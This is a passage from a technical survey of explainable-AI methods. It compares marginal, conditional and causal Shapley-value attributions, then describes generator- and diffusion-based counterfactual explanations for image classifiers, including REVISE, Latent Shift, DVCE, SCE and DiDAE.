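Under marginal filling, x₁ is 0 half the time even though x₂ is 1. So v({2}) = 1/2, and

φ₂ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

Causal filling requires knowing whether setting x₂ would change x₁ in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives rules for different causal structures. The last four rows of the table show the results of applying these rules to this example.

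| Filling | v({2}) | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal, if both share a cause | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal, if each affects the other | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

For example, suppose x₂ records whether an applicant has a job, x₁ records whether she receives payslips, and the bank's classifier uses only the payslips. Giving her a job would also give her payslips, so the job gets 1/4. If x₁ instead records the job and x₂ the payslips, the classifier uses only the job. Giving her payslips would not give her a job, so the payslips get 0. If the columns record payslips and pension contributions, which both result from having a job, setting one would not change the other, so the unused column again gets 0.

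### Direct and indirect effects

A credit of 1/4 for a column that f ignores makes more sense once we separate two ways in which a feature can matter. Heskes and colleagues split the change in v when feature j joins a set S into two parts. First they put xⱼ into the input but leave the distribution of the other unset features as it was. The resulting change in the average output is the direct effect. They then let those features respond to the change in feature j, and the further change is the indirect effect. If R now stands for the features still unset after j joins,

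direct = E[f(x_S, xⱼ, X_R) | do(x_S)] − E[f(x_S, Xⱼ, X_R) | do(x_S)],

indirect = E[f(x_S, xⱼ, X_R) | do(x_S, xⱼ)] − E[f(x_S, xⱼ, X_R) | do(x_S)].

Averaging each part over all orders gives the direct and indirect shares of the Shapley value. In the case where a job brings payslips, if the job is added first, setting the job field to 1 does not by itself change the average output, so the direct effect is 0. The resulting change in the payslips then raises the average output from 1/2 to 1, an indirect effect of 1/2. If the job is added after the payslips, both effects are 0. The job's Shapley value of 1/4 is therefore entirely indirect, while the payslips' 1/4 is entirely direct. Marginal filling can show only direct effects because it draws the other features from the same distribution whatever values are set.

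Heskes and colleagues use a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., to show that marginal values omit the season's effect on the weather. The temperature was about 13 °C on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explain the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal values include the season's effect, so they attribute the predictions to both season and temperature and explain the two days differently.

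A variant called asymmetric Shapley values uses only the orders in which causes join before their effects. In the payslip case, it would give the job the full 1/2 and the payslips 0, even though f uses only the payslips. Adding a causal link can also make these values jump, even if the link has zero strength. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. Each input gets 1/4 when the output is 1. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, but does not change the ordinary causal values.

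Heskes and colleagues argue that causal values fit the way people explain events, but leave testing this to future user studies. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), however, analysts compared several kinds of Shapley value and gave the highest clarity rating to one that draws every missing feature independently. That variant ignores even the correlations among the missing features, so it creates more unrealistic inputs than marginal filling does.

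### The argument for marginal filling

Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal filling relies on the distinction between an applicant's real attributes and the numbers fed to the algorithm. It has four premises:

1. The thing to explain is the output of f, rather than a fact about the applicant.
2. The inputs to f cause this output, and an analyst can set them directly.
3. The contribution of a set of inputs is the effect of setting them, so v(S) should be E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].
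4. Setting some inputs leaves the others as they were, because the inputs do not affect one another. Typing a new salary doesn't change the number in the balance field.

The other inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, which is marginal filling. Heskes and colleagues agree with premise 3 but apply the do-operator to the applicant's real attributes, which do affect one another. The two groups use the same causal calculus to answer different questions.

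The argument also explains why x₂ should get 0 when f ignores it. Shapley values give zero credit to a feature that contributes nothing to v, but a feature that f ignores can still contribute to v under conditional filling. Here v({2}) is higher than v(∅), so x₂ contributes to v and can receive credit.

The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, the software package that includes KernelSHAP, proposed conditional filling in theory but approximated it by marginal filling, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal filling is in fact the right choice. They support this with experiments on linear models, where they take the true contribution of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal Shapley values came much closer to this than conditional ones did. However, Chen and colleagues show with a formula that the marginal Shapley value of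 a linear model is exactly this quantity. The experiments therefore confirm that the software works, but they are not evidence that this is the right definition of a contribution.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds an argument against conditional filling. With two features, the conditional Shapley value is the average of the asymmetric Shapley values for two opposite causal models, one where x₁ affects x₂ and one where x₂ affects x₁. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the first model gives credits of (1/2, 0) and the second gives (0, 1/2), which average to (1/4, 1/4). Rozenfeld concludes that conditional filling treats every correlation as causation in both directions, and that analysts should not use it when features are correlated.

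This is a good reason not to read a conditional value as a causal effect. But a conditional value can also be read as a measure of information. Someone who learns only that x₂ = 1 can predict with certainty that f will return 1, regardless of whether x₂ causes that output. If the analyst wants to know how much x₂ reveals about the output, giving it some credit is not a mistake.

### Inputs that never occur

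The main objection to marginal filling is that it can produce impossible inputs. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object that it combines parts of different cases and runs the classifier on the results, which are unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

The example with two equal features shows how serious this can be. Marginal filling runs f on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Let a and b be the outputs for these two inputs, and suppose that f returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), as before. The marginal values at (1, 1) are then

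φ₁ = ¼ + (a − b)/4 and φ₂ = ¼ − (a − b)/4.

The split between the features thus depends entirely on f's outputs for inputs that never occur. For f = x₁, a = 1 and b = 0, so x₁ gets all the credit. For f = x₂, a = 0 and b = 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. If f returned 10 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1), the credits would be 2.75 and −2.25. All three classifiers give the same output for every input that does occur, and for all three, conditional filling gives each feature a credit of 1/4.

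*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers continuous data that all lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Changing a function away from this line can give it any marginal Shapley values without changing its predictions on the data. The paper concludes that the explanation is therefore not informative about the function's behaviour on the data.

Frye and colleagues used the same weakness to hide a dependence on sex. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal value of sex was zero for the retrained version, while conditional values were similar for both versions.

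Frye and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the correct explanations in advance. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In normal cases, all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. A detector separated the two groups perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give the first five features the most credit. Marginal filling gave wrong explanations for a quarter of the outliers when noise was low and for two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional filling made far fewer errors.

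Splicing caused the errors because combining parts of different normal cases creates new outliers. This makes outlier detection an especially hard test for marginal filling, since the detector is designed to respond to unusual combinations. The error rates probably don't apply to ordinary classifiers, but the problem would affect any classifier that behaves erratically on spliced inputs.

### Replies and a compromise

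One reply is that marginal filling describes f correctly even in the hidden-dependence case, because the retrained network makes little use of the sex column and gets nearly the same predictions from other columns that are correlated with sex. For an auditor, the zero is relevant evidence that the bank complies with a rule against using the column, but it could hide a violation of a rule against treating men and women differently.

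Conditional filling can cause the reverse error, giving credit to a feature the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They also computed attribution values for a fifth feature, body mass index, which the model did not use. Its value was zero under marginal filling, but under conditional filling it received credit and the other features received less. An analyst who relied on the conditional values would wrongly conclude that changing body mass index in the data would change the prediction.

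*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) defends conditional filling by arguing that unused features are rare, since most trained models use every available feature to some degree. This makes the zero-credit case less important, but conditional filling also moves credit between features that the model does use. In a linear model, the more strongly two features are correlated, the more of the credit due to one goes to the other.

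Rozenfeld calls the objection about impossible inputs a practical problem rather than a conceptual one. In his example, a data set records age and possession of a driver's licence, and marginal filling can produce a licensed driver under 16. He attributes the problem to sparse data and to models that extrapolate poorly, and expects that analysts can at least partly remedy it, even when the combinations are impossible. More data would help with combinations that are merely rare, but not in the example with two equal features, because real data would never include (1, 0) and f has no correct output for it.

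Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It sets features by intervention but averages only over inputs that fall in a region Z of realistic data:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

One test of ManifoldShap used a function that returned x₁ and ignored x₂, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two. ManifoldShap wrongly ranked x₂ as more important for 4% of 500 inputs, compared with more than 30% for conditional filling and none for unrestricted intervention. A second test kept the same function within a region containing 99.9% of the data but made it depend heavily on x₂ outside that region. Unrestricted intervention then ranked x₂ higher for more than half of the inputs, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

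Taufiq and colleagues also tested ManifoldShap on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, using a classifier that depended only on race for realistic inputs and only on two made-up columns for unrealistic ones. The made-up columns were correlated with race. Marginal and conditional filling both ranked a made-up column first more often than race. Marginal filling failed because of the unrealistic inputs, and conditional filling failed because of the correlation. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a made-up column first. But the test favoured ManifoldShap, because the same region Z was used to build the deceptive classifier and to restrict the averages.

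The compromise works less well when realistic inputs occupy only a thin part of the input space, as Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with two equal features, the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Under the restriction, setting x₂ to 1 leaves only (1, 1), so the unused feature gets an attribution of 1/4, as it does with conditional filling. ManifoldShap therefore helps most when features are correlated but still vary separately.

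### Learning about the world

Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal values, which are "true to the model", nor conditional values, which are "true to the data", are right in general. To show where each is useful, they first trained a model to predict default using records from a lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in rank order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much more when the ranking was based on marginal values. Since this test edits the model's inputs, it favors a method that measures how the model responds to edits.

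In the second case, the aim was to find genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they spread credit across each group. But marginal values did about as well when the linear model itself spread its coefficients across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

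Frye and colleagues explain why conditional values can be informative about the data. If a classifier's scores equal the true probabilities, conditional filling makes v(S) the probability of the class given the features in S, which does not depend on f. As a classifier becomes more accurate, its conditional explanation therefore describes the data it learned from more and that particular classifier less.

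Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that such values can mislead even about the data. In their example, a blood glucose reading depends on whether a patient has diabetes and on how many carbohydrates she had for breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise.

Breakfast has no effect on diabetes in this example. But 129 is the reading we expect from a patient without diabetes who ate 110 grams of carbohydrates, whereas after 60 grams it is halfway between the readings we expect with and without diabetes. For a given reading, a larger breakfast therefore means diabetes is less likely, so Shapley values computed from the conditional probabilities make carbohydrates appear protective. This is collider bias, an association between two causes that appears when we hold their common effect fixed.

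Martin and Haufe avoid this problem by intervening on the other features instead of conditioning on them. They replace E[Y | Xⱼ, X_S] with E[Y | Xⱼ, do(X_S)], where Y is the true label. If someone sets the glucose reading, it is no longer evidence about diabetes, so carbohydrates get a value of zero. This value describes the disease rather than the classifier f. A good classifier lowers its score after a large breakfast to correct for the meal's effect on glucose, so a negative value for carbohydrates would correctly describe f. But the example weakens the case for using conditional values to learn about the world, because they can suggest an effect that doesn't exist, and correcting this requires the causal knowledge that conditional filling was meant to make unnecessary.

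Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also object to causal filling. In their example, X₁ affects X₂ and both affect the output. They consider it incoherent to set X₂ to its observed value without also setting X₁ to the value that helped produce it. This objection is weak, because it would apply to any intervention on a variable that has causes. Their alternative is still useful, because it intervenes on single causal links. This separates X₁'s direct influence on the output from its influence on X₂, and credits X₂ only for the effect that does not come from X₁.

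All these causal methods need information that the classifier can't supply. Heskes and colleagues require a partial causal order of the features and, for features at the same level, whether a common cause or mutual influence explains their correlation. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead estimates the causal structure from data, which saves the analyst work but relies on assumptions that the data can't fully test. Methods that leave out the causal structure still make assumptions about it. Heskes and colleagues prove that causal filling would give the marginal values if common causes explained all the correlations, and the conditional values if all the features influenced one another.

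### Matching the filling to the question

In practice, the software often makes the choice. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular program for models built from decision trees, use marginal filling by default. Conditional filling is harder because it requires a distribution for the missing features given every possible set of known ones. An analyst should instead start from the question:

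| Question about a refused loan | Filling | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| How does the score respond to the number in the salary field? | Marginal | Realistic inputs, and any effect of salary through other fields |
| How much does knowing the salary tell us about the score? | Conditional | The guarantee that unused fields get zero |
| How would the score change if the applicant's real salary changed? | Causal | Independence from assumptions about the world |

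An analyst who chooses marginal filling should look at a sample of the filled-in applications. If many describe people who could not exist, the analyst can treat closely linked fields as a single feature. In the example with two equal features, the pair then gets 1/2 under every filling, but the explanation no longer shows which of the two the classifier uses.

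## Changing the latent code of a generator trained without the classifier

Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the features. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "with $5,000 more in the balance field, the classifier would have approved the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turn the search for such a change into an optimisation problem, which is to find the x′ that minimises

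λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here y′ is the output we want, and d measures how far x′ is from the original input x. The search increases λ, the weight on reaching y′, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The choice of d can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of its values from their median) and adding up the results. The refused applicant needs either $5,000 more in the balance field or $25,000 more in the salary field. If the typical deviations are $10,000 for balances and $20,000 for salaries, d is 0.5 for the balance edit and 1.25 for the salary edit, so the counterfactual changes the balance. If balances typically deviate by only $2,000, d is 2.5 for the balance edit, so the counterfactual changes the salary instead.

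Minimising the sum of absolute changes also tends to concentrate the edit in a few features. Minimising the sum of squared dollar changes would instead add about $962 to the salary and $4,808 to the balance, which is harder to take in than a change to one field.

### Why the search fails on pixels

On a photograph, this search usually finds a change too small for a person to see. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers studying attacks on image classifiers had already worked on nearly the same problem, and they call an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name".

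A two-pixel example shows the problem. Suppose both pixels are equally bright in every real picture, and the classifier f(x) = 10x₁ − 9x₂ changes class at 0.6. For real pictures, f equals the shared brightness b, because 10b − 9b = b. If both pixels are 0.4, the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance, that reaches 0.6 raises x₁ by 0.011 and lowers x₂ by 0.010. This hardly alters the picture, but the pixels are no longer equal, so the result could not be a real picture. A real picture would need both pixels at 0.6 to change class.

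A photograph has far more directions of this kind. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number is a brightness from 0 to 1, and the score changes at a rate of only 0.001 with respect to each. Changing every number by 0.004 in whichever direction raises the score would then raise it by about 0.6, although nobody could see the difference. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether x′ is possible matters at least as much as how close it is to x.

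### Searching over latent codes

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, make this a condition of the search: x′ must be reasonably likely under the distribution of the data. To approximate the condition, they train a generator on the data used to train the classifier and search over its latent codes. The problem becomes finding the z that minimises

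ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) + λ · c(x, G(z)),

where ℓ measures how far the classifier is from the desired output, c is a distance, and λ now weights the distance. Their algorithm, REVISE, has four steps:

1. Encode the input as z = E(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to z, and take a small step that lowers the objective.
3. Decode the new code and run f on the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the class changes. The last decoded input is the counterfactual.

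*xGEMs* (2018) had earlier proposed explaining classifiers with examples generated along the data manifold, and used them to detect bias.

Backpropagation through G turns the pixel gradient into a gradient with respect to z, discarding any direction in which G cannot move the picture. A perfect generator for the two-pixel pictures is G(z) = (z, z), so f(G(z)) = z. The search raises z from 0.4 to 0.6, giving a real picture of the other class. This correctly describes how f treats real pictures, but it does not show that f responds to the two pixels in opposite ways.

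A trained generator is less reliable. Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit records, using a variational autoencoder that handles mixed column types. For one client expected to default, an earlier method that did not model the data recommended raising the most recent payment from 80 to 6,010. REVISE spread the change over seven columns and, for a linear classifier, cut the months overdue from 12 to about 1. But for a neural network, it produced an impossible record in which the most recent bill, 2,060, exceeded the largest bill of the past six months, 1,549. It also lowered the most recent payment to 0, which would be strange advice for someone trying to avoid default.

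### Latent Shift

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, developed a simpler method for chest X-rays, which computes the gradient only once:

1. Train an autoencoder on X-rays, separately from the classifier. Its decoder, which they write D, serves as the generator.
2. Encode the X-ray as z = E(x).
3. Compute ∂f(D(z))/∂z, the direction in latent space in which the score rises fastest.
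4. Move the code along this direction by several amounts λ, some negative: z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z.
5. Decode each z_λ and join the pictures into a short video.

At λ = 0 the video shows the autoencoder's reconstruction of the X-ray. If λ is too small, the score hardly changes, and if it is too large, the picture becomes distorted. Cohen and colleagues therefore search for one λ that lowers the score by 30% and another that raises it by 5%. They allowed a larger fall than rise because a disease was easiest to recognise when the video removed it. For a still image, they record the largest change in each pixel across the video.

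The length of the latent code, known as the bottleneck size, had a large effect on the pictures. For a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, a long code produced spotty changes around the heart that did not clearly alter its size. With shorter codes, the heart grew and shrank. When the code was too short, the autoencoder lost small structures such as the ribs. Cohen and colleagues chose a code of 4,608 numbers.

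The likely reason is that a longer code lets the decoder reproduce finer detail, including the irregular patterns of adversarial changes. A decoder that could reproduce every picture exactly would allow any change that a pixel search could make. Longer codes also gave explanations that overlapped more with the regions experts had marked, even though the pictures looked worse, so this overlap is a poor guide to the right length. But Cohen and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, and a length of 4,608 may not suit other images or autoencoders.

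Because the autoencoder is separate from the classifier, an analyst can use it to explain several classifiers. In one comparison, the explanation for "enlarged heart" altered mostly the right side of the heart for one classifier and both sides for another. Both explanations used the same autoencoder, so the difference came from the classifiers. Cohen and colleagues also tested the method by randomising a classifier's weights and by showing the videos to two radiologists.

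### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model can keep a picture realistic throughout the search, because each denoising step moves it towards the kind of image the model learned from. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use this in a method called DVCE:

1. Add noise to the photograph, but stop halfway, after 100 of 200 steps, so that its overall structure survives.
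2. From the noisy picture, predict what the clean picture would look like. This is necessary because f learned from clean pictures and its gradients on noisy ones are unreliable.
3. Run f on the prediction. Compute one gradient that raises the probability of the target class and another that increases the distance from the original photograph.
4. Remove a little noise, as the diffusion model normally would, but shift the result along the first gradient and against the second.
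5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

If g_c is the gradient for the class and g_d the gradient for the distance, the shift in step 4 is proportional to

0.1 · g_c/‖g_c‖ − 0.15 · g_d/‖g_d‖.

Dividing each gradient by its length allows the same two weights to work for different photographs and classifiers.

Some diffusion models are trained on labelled images and can generate an image of a requested class. If the requested class were "tiger", such a model could add stripes whether or not f uses stripes to classify images. Augustin and colleagues therefore use a model trained without labels, so that all the information about the target class has to come from f.

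They could not fully keep to this principle, because with ordinary classifiers the guidance still produced tiny changes that resembled adversarial ones. They therefore add a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes, whose gradients are less noisy. They follow its gradient, but if it points more than 30° away from the gradient of f, they first rotate it until the angle is 30°. A small step in the rotated direction always raises the target score of f, at 87% of the steepest possible rate. But the rotated vector also has a component perpendicular to the gradient of f, half as long as the vector itself, which comes from the second classifier. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) report in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that the second classifier influences what appears in DVCE's pictures.

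Farid and colleagues avoid the second classifier by running the diffusion on the short codes of an autoencoder. They first tried following the gradient of f in the autoencoder's latent space without diffusion, much as REVISE does, but got only imperceptible adversarial changes. So working in a latent space is not enough if the decoder can also reproduce adversarial patterns. Adding the diffusion model gave more meaningful changes.

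To remove the remaining adversarial changes, Farid and colleagues use a diffusion model that can draw a requested class or follow a text description. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the target class specified and once without. The difference between the predictions shows how the diffusion model itself would make the picture look more like that class. They compare this difference with the gradient of f at each position in the latent code, and set the gradient to zero wherever the angle between the two is too large.

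On ImageNet, this filter made the counterfactuals more realistic but less likely to reach the target class. The share that reached it fell from 98% to 83%, while the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, fell from 21.7 to 14.0. A version guided by text reached the target 84% of the time, with a distance of 21.0. The filter may also remove the most useful edits. If f recognises a class by a cue that the diffusion model does not associate with that class, such as a watermark, the two directions will differ and the cue may never appear.

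Farid and colleagues nevertheless used the method to find weaknesses in a classifier, which they then checked on other photographs. The classifier had labelled a young bald eagle "kite", and the counterfactual that corrected the label gave the bird a white head, which young eagles have not yet developed. They collected 50 photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and the classifier mislabelled 88% of them. It also mislabelled 74% of painted wooden spoons and 48% of closed-toe sandals, two other weaknesses that counterfactuals had suggested.

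### Restricting the edit to a region

A realistic counterfactual can still be hard to interpret if it changes many things at once. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier labelled it "bulbul", another bird. The method changed the head and feathers, but also the copyright caption and the texture of the branch. Someone who expects the classifier to rely on the bird's appearance would probably credit the feathers, but the picture gives no more evidence for the feathers than for the caption.

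Their remedy is to choose a region R in advance and leave every pixel outside it unchanged. An inpainting model, guided by the gradient of f, then fills R with new content that should be realistic, fit the rest of the photograph and make f return the target class. The model starts from the photograph with R covered or partly noised, so f can use the intact surroundings from the first step. The user can draw R by hand, or a program can divide the photograph into small squares, add up the importance scores that an attribution method gives to the pixels in each, and keep the highest-scoring squares.

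Sobieski and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on pairs of similar ImageNet classes. When turning zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses) or sorrels into zebras, it succeeded for 95% of pictures when it could edit 10% of the image, and for almost 100% when it could edit 30%. DVCE succeeded for 58%, and the two filtered versions of latent diffusion for 81% and 88%. The Fréchet Inception Distance was 8.0 with the 10% region, compared with 33.1 for DVCE. Part of that improvement comes from the constraint, because nine-tenths of each picture is an unaltered photograph.

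When the decision changes, the new content of R must be the reason, because nothing else differs. The same is true when a region is covered with grey, but here the new content also shows something the classifier accepts as the target class. This test does not identify which property of the new content matters. If R covers the jay's body, both the colour and the pattern of the feathers may change. When an attribution method chooses R automatically, any part of the picture it misses is never tested.

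### Smoother gradients and several answers

Diffusion keeps the search near realistic pictures, but a classifier can have small irregularities there too. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, therefore replace the gradient of f with that of a smoother classifier trained to imitate f. Their method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), stops the search only when f itself changes its decision. After every step, it restores the original pixels in parts of the picture that the edit does not need. When it looks for a second counterfactual, it blocks the changes that produced the first.

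The smoothing was essential on a synthetic test called Square, in which the classifier judges the brightness of a small square on a larger background. The full SCE method changed the decision for every picture, but without the smoother classifier it did so for only 2%. Without the diffusion model, it still changed 48.5% of decisions, but most of these changes were probably adversarial, since only 41% of them also changed the decision of another imitation of f, compared with 96% for the full method.

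SCE also produced more varied counterfactuals than earlier methods. For a blond-hair classifier, one counterfactual changed the hair colour and another changed features associated with the person's sex. The second shows that the classifier uses a shortcut, because its output should depend only on the hair.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues test whether such pictures are useful by using them to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the correct answers identifies counterfactuals that changed the decision without changing the true class. The researchers add these to the training data with their original label and retrain the classifier. The "gain" is the share of the classifier's errors that disappear. On Square, SCE had a gain of 93%, compared with 9% for the best of three earlier diffusion methods. On tissue images in which every malignant training sample came from one hospital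 and every benign one from another, the gain was 22%, compared with 16%.

SCE needs a diffusion model trained on the relevant kind of image. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) instead uses large pretrained generators, Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs and PathLDM for tissue images. It searches their latent codes, estimates the clean image in one step to save time, and uses masks to keep each edit small and to make later counterfactuals differ from earlier ones. It still requires training the smooth imitation of f for each classifier.

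This allowed them to work with faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At that size, the counterfactuals for a blond-hair classifier also changed eye colour, which correlates with hair colour in the data. An older, lower-resolution method missed this change. On the tissue images the gain was 48%, more than double that of SCE. For the ordinary blond-hair classifier, however, 87% of the changed decisions carried over to an imitation, compared with 100% for SCE. Using the raw gradient of f instead of the smooth one reduced the 87% to 44%.

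These carry-over rates probably overstate how well methods that use a smooth imitation of the classifier work, because the classifier that checks the result resembles the one that guided the search. The gain in accuracy is a better test because it is measured on real pictures.

### Editing without a search

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) removes the gradient search. Its method, DiDAE, uses an unchanged visual foundation model, a large network such as CLIP that turns pictures into general-purpose codes, and trains a diffusion model to turn those codes back into pictures. DiDAE also builds a dictionary of directions in the latent space, each of which ideally corresponds to one property, such as hair colour. A separate noise code preserves details such as the background.

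To explain a classifier f, DiDAE first fits a linear approximation w·z to its output. Moving the code along a dictionary direction v by

δ = −2(w·z)/(w·v) · v

changes w·z to −w·z, which puts the code equally far on the other side of the decision boundary. One such calculation and one decoding give a counterfactual for each direction. The first version produced 64 pictures per second on Square, whereas SCE needed about 50 seconds for each. SCE still did better at changing decisions and repairing classifiers. Bender and Morik suggest that their decoder lost detail and that some edits moved the code too far from the data.

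The extended version in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It stores the noise from each diffusion step, so an unedited code reproduces the original picture exactly. It also moves the chosen property to the highest or lowest value seen in a set of real pictures, instead of moving the code by a formula based on the decision boundary. The table compares it with SCE by the percentage of attempts that changed the decision in a way that carried over to an imitation.

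| Images | Method | Pictures per second | Decisions changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | SCE | 0.02 | 92% | 91% |
| Square | DiDAE | 48 | 82% | 77% |
| Faces, blond hair | SCE | 0.02 | 97% | 23% |
| Faces, blond hair | DiDAE | 14 | 59% | 36% |
| Tissue | SCE | 0.02 | 43% | 22% |
| Tissue | DiDAE | 0.35 | 58% | 35% |

On faces, SCE changed more decisions but was less useful for repairing the classifier. Bender, Kunz and colleagues attribute this to masks and textures that SCE painted on some faces, which changed the decisions of several classifiers without revealing a meaningful property. The tissue result is less certain, because SCE ran only once and DiDAE's gain varied considerably between runs.

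The speed makes it possible to test a whole dictionary against one classifier. The program first selects directions that appear in a sparse linear approximation of f, then decodes the edits that should change the decision. It counts an edit only if f changes its decision on the decoded picture and the foundation model detects the intended change in the property. Many edits that work in the latent space fail this check once decoded. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, one direction appeared to change 309 decisions, but only 4 of those changes passed the check. The direction for water jets, a shortcut that the researchers had planted, fell from 444 changes to 92 but still ranked first.

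The ranking revealed a previously unreported shortcut in a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. The classifier tends to label a view along railway tracks "freight car" even when there is no car in the picture. Retraining raised the average accuracy over four groups of pictures from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak evidence that retraining fixed the problem, because one group had only 28 pictures, and classifying one more of them correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points. Many of the edits were also far from minimal, because they redrew the whole scene instead of just adding tracks.

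### Choosing a generator, a distance, a region and a number

The generator limits what a counterfactual can show. Using a general-purpose model saves training time, but Farid and colleagues warn that it may do poorly on specialised images, such as medical ones, and may carry social biases into the explanation. Encoding and decoding the original without editing it is a simple first check. If a small scar or a hospital's marker disappears, editing the code cannot reliably show whether the classifier uses it.

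A stronger distance penalty does not always give a clearer explanation. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues describe a face already on the border between "smiling" and "serious". A faint combination of unrelated pixel changes could change its classification, but an obvious change to the mouth would be more informative to a person. Pixel distances are also misleading when a decoder redraws the whole picture. Farid and colleagues' latent diffusion counterfactuals were about twice as far from the originals as DVCE's, partly because the decoder had filled in fine detail unrelated to the class. Measuring the distance from the unedited reconstruction avoids counting those differences.

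A fixed region is useful for questions about things with a definite location, such as a caption or a bird's head, but much less useful for properties that overlap. Hair colour and apparent sex both affect large parts of a portrait, so a mask cannot cleanly separate them. An edit along a dictionary direction is more likely to separate them, but this depends on the dictionary, because a direction may combine properties that a person would consider separate.

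One counterfactual rarely shows everything that a classifier's output depends on. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals changed a black student's race, which shows that the prediction for that student depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction is independent of race, because it describes only one way to change the output. SCE usually finds at most two counterfactuals for a picture before its masks block further changes, while DiDAE can try every direction in its dictionary. The blond-hair classifier would have seemed to work as intended if an analyst had stopped after the picture with darker hair.

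## Training a generator to show what a classifier uses

Editing a latent code can show that a classifier uses some property only if the generator can reproduce that property. A generator trained on retinal photographs, for example, may reproduce the overall look of an eye but leave out the small lesions that a diagnosis depends on. One remedy is to use the classifier when training the generator, so that the latent code has to include whatever changes the classifier's output. This approach comes mainly from two methods, published in 2020 and 2021, that use the classifier differently in training.

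### Factors that move the output and factors that do not

*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) splits the latent code into two groups of numbers, α and β. Changing the K numbers in α should change the classifier's output, while the L numbers in β should describe everything else about the input. For a classifier that sorts objects by colour, α would ideally control the colour and β the shape. Training requires the classifier's class probabilities and their gradients with respect to the input, but no labels for the properties that α and β should represent.

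The causal graph has arrows from α and β to the input X = G(α, β), and from X to Y. Here Y is the class that f assigns, not the true class, because the aim is to explain f. Nothing in the graph connects α with β except their common effect on X. The graph also doesn't say which factors matter to the classifier, since both groups affect X. That difference has to come from training, which looks for the generator G that maximises

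C(α, Y) + λ · D(p(G(α, β)), p(X)).

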